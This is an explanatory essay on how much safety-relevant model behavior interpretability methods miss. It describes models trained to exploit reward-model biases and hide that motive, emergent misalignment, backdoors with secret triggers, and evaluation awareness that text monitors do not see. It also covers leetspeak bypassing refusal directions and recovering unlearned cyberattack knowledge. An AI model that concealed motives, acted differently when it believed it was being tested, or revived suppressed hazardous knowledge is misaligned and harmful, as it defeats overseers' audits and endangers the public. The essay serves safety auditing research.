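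The circuits found for different bands of token frequency had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches on the same band. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped the model copy common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping tests also found the model's internal activations interchangeable between bands. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

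Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different parts of the model, and the tests detected both the structural and the functional difference.

A looser test would have hidden most of this. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all of a head's outgoing connections even if the circuit includes only one of them. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the chosen connections.

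So differences between circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms, at least when the same search method found all the circuits. The study does not cover disagreements between methods such as EAP-IG and RelP. The 99% figure comes from a test that kept the core and left out the other parts, so it can't rule out another route to the behavior through those parts.

### When non-uniqueness defeats a claim of location

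Researchers could test whether the parts found are unique by collecting many sets of parts that can each produce the behavior, using different search methods, kinds of ablation and, for features, dictionaries trained with different seeds and sizes. In separate tests, they would then remove only the parts that all the sets share, each set on its own, and all the sets together. If removing only the shared parts ends the behavior, the differences between the sets matter little for anyone who wants to remove the behavior. If the behavior survives when either of two sets is removed but not when both are, the sets contain separate routes to it. If it survives when all the sets are removed together, the researchers have missed a route.

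Researchers would also have to compare how much removing the parts found damages other tasks with how much removing those tasks' own circuits damages them. A shared core of nearly every MLP block would pass the removal test for almost any behavior.

The list of parts might never be complete, as the nine Pythia dictionaries suggest, but this matters only if new sets reveal new ways to produce the behavior. To check, researchers could remove everything found so far and search the damaged model again, on inputs as varied as those they care about. Non-uniqueness would not threaten the claim of location if repeated searches found nothing that restored the behavior, but it would defeat the claim if they kept finding sets that did.

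## How much safety-relevant behavior is missed

No study has measured what share of a model's safety-relevant behavior a small set of features misses. The published figures measure narrower quantities, such as how often an auditor finds one planted motive, and they can't be averaged because they are fractions of different totals.

For a single behavior, the share missed is

$$1 - \frac{\text{ways of producing the behavior that researchers have found}}{\text{all the ways the model can produce it}} .$$

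Researchers can tell what fraction of a model's safety-relevant behaviors they have missed only if they planted the behaviors themselves or can test every input. They can test all 16.8 million possible inputs to a tiny transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, but a chat model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts. The most informative evidence about large models therefore comes from planted behaviors and from attempts to remove knowledge that researchers had already confirmed the model had.

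### A rare route inside a good average

Suppose a behavior appears on 1,000 test prompts. On 980 of them the model uses a route that researchers have located, and on the other 20 it uses a different one. A circuit that contains only the located route keeps the full score on the 980 prompts and none on the 20, so its average faithfulness is 0.98 even though it misses the second route entirely. A circuit that keeps 98% of the score on every prompt has the same average, so telling the two circuits apart requires the scores for individual prompts.

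The 2% also applies only to this set of prompts. If $p_r$ is the share of the behavior that runs through route $r$ in actual use, then

$$\text{share missed} = \sum_{r \text{ not found}} p_r .$$

If the second route handles requests in an unusual script, it might account for 2% of a test set and 0.1% of ordinary use. An attacker who discovers it could send only requests in that script, and the share missed would then be 100%. In a real example, removing the English refusal direction had almost no effect on refusals of leetspeak requests.

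Random testing is a slow way to rule out rare routes. If a method misses the behavior on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For $n = 300$, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. So after 300 tests without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still about 1%, or 10,000 misses in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million tests without a miss. The test prompts would also have to come from the same mix as real use, which is hard to achieve for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

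### Harmful requests on unfamiliar data

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to choose the features. They counted a request as harmful even if it came with a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safety training) and the model complied. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous request contained.

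They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless disguises. Their baseline was a linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which classifies prompts using a weighted sum of all the entries in an activation. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.999, so it ranked about 0.1% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order.

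No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 features did, and it was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a detector with only a few readable features should be less able to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

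They also trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction:

| SAE | AUROC lost on familiar test prompts | AUROC lost on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose to about 4.9% on unfamiliar prompts. The loss on unfamiliar prompts was about 27 times the loss on familiar ones with this SAE, and about 16 times with the other. Someone who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the features kept practically everything. This is the best direct evidence that a set of features can look complete on the data used to choose it but leave out something important.

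The share of harmful requests that features miss depends on where a developer sets the alarm threshold, so it isn't necessarily 4.8%. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses the lost information when it refuses. They also aren't sure why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the SAEs may have failed to learn those concepts cleanly.

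The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs in one respect. Smith and colleagues had used SAE features to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and then cleaned the data. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks.

### Misaligned personas

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave much more broadly. In 2025, OpenAI used an SAE to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined. Steering models toward it made them misbehave, and steering them away from it improved their behavior.

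OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a different feature, an "assistant persona" feature that was much less active in misaligned models than in the control models. When researchers steered toward it, the misalignment score fell below 1%, the lowest score for any single feature.

That is a very good result for controlling the model, but it measures the misbehavior left after adding a helpful-assistant signal, not after removing the misaligned persona. A strong assistant signal could override several routes to misbehavior even if no one has found them. The score also covers only the questions in OpenAI's test, so it can't rule out misbehavior on other kinds of requests.

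The search method could also miss safety-relevant behavior, because it is good at finding the main cause of a broad change but much less suited to finding a rare cause. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a first step that kept only the features whose activations differed most between the models before and after fine-tuning. Suppose one feature rises by 0.5 on every prompt, and another rises by 20 on one prompt in 1,000. The second has an average change of only 0.02, so a ranking by average change would discard it, even if it controlled the worst behavior.

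### A quarter of the prompts

Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although the examples in their paper were all successes. This estimate may be the nearest thing to a general success rate for explanations built from features.

The researchers chose the prompts and judged the graphs by their own satisfaction, so the estimate doesn't mean that the graphs miss three-quarters of the model's behavior. A graph can give insight despite large error nodes, and a disappointing graph may lack only one step. The estimate also measures something different from the 50% next-token match of the transcoder model behind the graphs, which doesn't require human understanding.

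For someone investigating a particular incident, though, a quarter is a useful starting estimate of the chance that a graph will give a satisfying explanation. The odds may be worse for strange prompts like the scrambled malware request.

### Finding one hidden motive

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation into a few paragraphs of text instead of a few features. One copy of the model describes the activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied in May 2026 recovered 60% to 80% of the activations' variance.

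One test of NLAs used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models scored this higher. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models.

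According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on general text did not help. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected those habits. A researcher with only those features could have explained the chocolate habit well without finding the motive behind it.

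The failure rate of at least 85% is a fraction of audits of one model, so it doesn't show what share of hidden motives NLAs would miss. Repeating the audit might help. If each run had an independent 12% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72 .$$

But about nine of the ten reports would be wrong, and outside an exercise, nobody has an answer key to identify the right one.

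The agents' success also depended on which layer they examined. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model identified only individual biases. NLAs helped the agents connect the habits to a motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The descriptions are often wrong in detail. The Decoder reports that they got the general topic right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers right only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across many tokens and check them by other means.

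NLA descriptions have also shown signs of evaluation awareness in ordinary Claude models that the models' text does not reveal. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, these signs appeared 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% on real conversations. A monitor that reads only the model's text therefore probably misses a good deal of evaluation awareness.

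How much the NLAs miss is harder to determine, because nobody can observe what the model represents about its situation. They certainly miss some cases, since in a blackmail test they flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model explicitly stated its awareness. The researchers sampled only 50 random tokens from each response of several thousand tokens. If signs of awareness appear at 1% of the tokens, a sample of 50 will include one only about 40% of the time. But sampling can't be the full explanation, because the descriptions of tokens right beside an explicit statement often showed no sign of awareness.

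### Fifty-eight planted behaviors

A test on one model can't give a miss rate for behaviors in general. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested many planted behaviors by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, describes 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behavior and 10 controls. Some had learned false facts, some exploited flaws in how their work was scored, and some hinted at a secret word but refused to confirm it.

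Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, for 174 audits per set. When it could only read outputs, it identified the behavior in 40% of audits. When it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, the rate rose to 61%. Adding neuron readings raised it to 75%. Over all 68 models, the auditor did better with the neuron readings on 31 and worse on one.

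Even the best set of tools failed in a quarter of audits. Three audits of the same model are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the 58 models than the 174 audits. With 58 results, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of what each model had been trained to do.

Internal evidence can reveal a behavior that never appears in the outputs an auditor reads. In one case, researchers had trained a model to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared, which makes it the extreme case of a rare route. Reading more of the same outputs would not have revealed it, but the auditor got all three audits right by using readings of changes in the neurons.

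Being able to find such a behavior doesn't mean being able to remove it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (behaviors that a secret trigger sets off) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They first steered the models along a direction from an earlier backdoor-detection method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. This worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single setting disabled the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

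### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. The share of behavior missed is easier to calculate for unlearning than for most safety behaviors, because researchers can test what the model knew beforehand. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some scored close to 25%, about what guessing among four options would give.

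Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers, instead of asking it for a letter. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The methods hid the model's answers in two main ways. Those that looked most successful on the ordinary test behaved like backdoors triggered by cybersecurity text, which set off a disturbance that spread through the model's later computation. Other methods let the model work out the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers, partly through a 3- to 50-fold increase in the strength of neurons that are active on all text. In some models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made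 suppressed answers top-ranked again.

For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Some of these correct rankings are luck. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and ranks the options at random on the rest, it ranks the correct answer first with probability $k + (1-k)/4$. On this assumption, the share of answers the model could still recognize rose from 9–29% to 63–79%.

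Shone and Dunlap located the mechanism that hid the knowledge. The knowledge itself is much less compact. In their companion study of facts, removing 15 of 18 test facts took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. So the compact part works mainly as a switch, as the sycophancy directions seem to.

Researchers have also recovered unlearned knowledge without examining neurons. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, who fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts. Accuracy on other facts, which the models couldn't have deduced from the first ones, returned to 88% of its original level. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft study that recovered knowledge using only reworded questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) puts the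 highest recovery rate at 84.3% of tests.

The nine models that didn't meet Shone and Dunlap's criterion may have lost the knowledge, or their training may have hidden it in a way this test doesn't reveal. A model that ranks the right answer first among four also might not be able to produce it without seeing the options. For a multiple-choice score, then, "hidden" means that the information is still available to someone who looks for it, but not necessarily to an ordinary user.

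### What each figure is a fraction of

| Evidence | Figure | What it is a fraction of |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, probe on SAE reconstructions | About 4.0% to 4.9% in the wrong order | Pairs of one harmful and one harmless unfamiliar prompt |
| OpenAI, steering toward the assistant feature | Below 1% remaining | Score on OpenAI's misalignment test |
| Anthropic's attribution graphs | About 25% explained satisfactorily | Prompts that the researchers tried |
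| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLAs without training data | 12% to 15% successful | Audits of one model with one hidden motive |
| Shone and Dunlap, audits with neuron readings | 75% successful | 174 audits of 58 planted behaviors |
| Shone and Dunlap, unlearning | 61% (14 of 23) still ranked most known answers first | Unlearned models |
| Microsoft's unlearning study | Up to 84.3% recovered | Tests of supposedly forgotten facts |

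The 25% failure rate in Shone and Dunlap's audits is the closest to a usable estimate of how many behaviors go unnoticed, because the audits covered many behaviors that Shone and Dunlap already knew. But the rate is for an AI auditor with several tools, and an audit could succeed without identifying every route to the behavior. None of these figures is a miss rate for a small set of features that reproduces a behavior.

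### How far planted behaviors stand in for natural ones

Planted behaviors are probably easier to find in some respects. Shone and Dunlap could compare each fine-tuned model with the version from just before the behavior was added. If a behavior emerges gradually over months of training, along with thousands of other changes, a developer may have no such version to compare against. Researchers also tend to plant behaviors they can describe in a sentence, since a grader needs a description to compare with the auditor's report.

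The invented documents also made the NLA test easier by giving the model a name for its motive. In successful audits, the descriptions often contained the phrase "reward model biases" or something similar. A motive that arose without any documents about it might have no such label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related concern that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

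In other respects, planted behaviors may be harder to find. Researchers trained the Haiku model to conceal its motive, and they gave the food backdoor a trigger that auditors would be unlikely to try. Many natural problems are less hidden. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, which anyone could see. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of another language, and this led researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated into English.

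That case is good evidence that the method can work on a problem nobody planted. It doesn't establish a success rate, because nobody counts the natural behaviors the method missed. Success rates for planted behaviors measure how well the tools work under known conditions, and could be too high or too low for natural behaviors.

### A fraction that researchers could use

To measure what share of a behavior's routes a method finds, researchers could plant behaviors with several routes each and vary how often each route is used, from half of all prompts to one in 100,000. They would confirm each route by disabling the others. They would then score the method separately at each level of rarity, so that good results on common routes couldn't make up for missing all the rare ones.

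Measuring the miss rate would take many models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviors. If a method found all 56, its miss rate on similar behaviors could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, researchers would need about 300 models and no misses.

For natural behaviors, researchers could adapt a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams would search the same model separately, using different methods. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ behaviors, with $m$ in common, an estimate of the total is

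$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} .$$

If one team finds 30 behaviors, another finds 20, and 15 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. Together the teams have found 35, so they have missed about 5, or 12.5%. This calculation assumes that the behaviors one team finds are no easier than the rest for the other team to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the model had another 40 behaviors that neither method could detect, the teams would get the same numbers but would have missed 45 of 80.

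Real incidents can help check for such shared blind spots because they come to light without either method. When a model misbehaves after release, its developer could give a stored copy to auditors who haven't heard about the incident and record whether they find the behavior. The developer would need to choose AI auditors carefully, since newer models' training data may include reports of the incident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their auditor partly because it lacked knowledge of the original study of the planted motive.

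Anthropic searched its own records and found four serious cybersecurity incidents. Even if auditors had found the underlying behavior in all four, the result would still be consistent with a miss rate of 50%. Developers would therefore have to pool their incidents to learn much about the miss rate.
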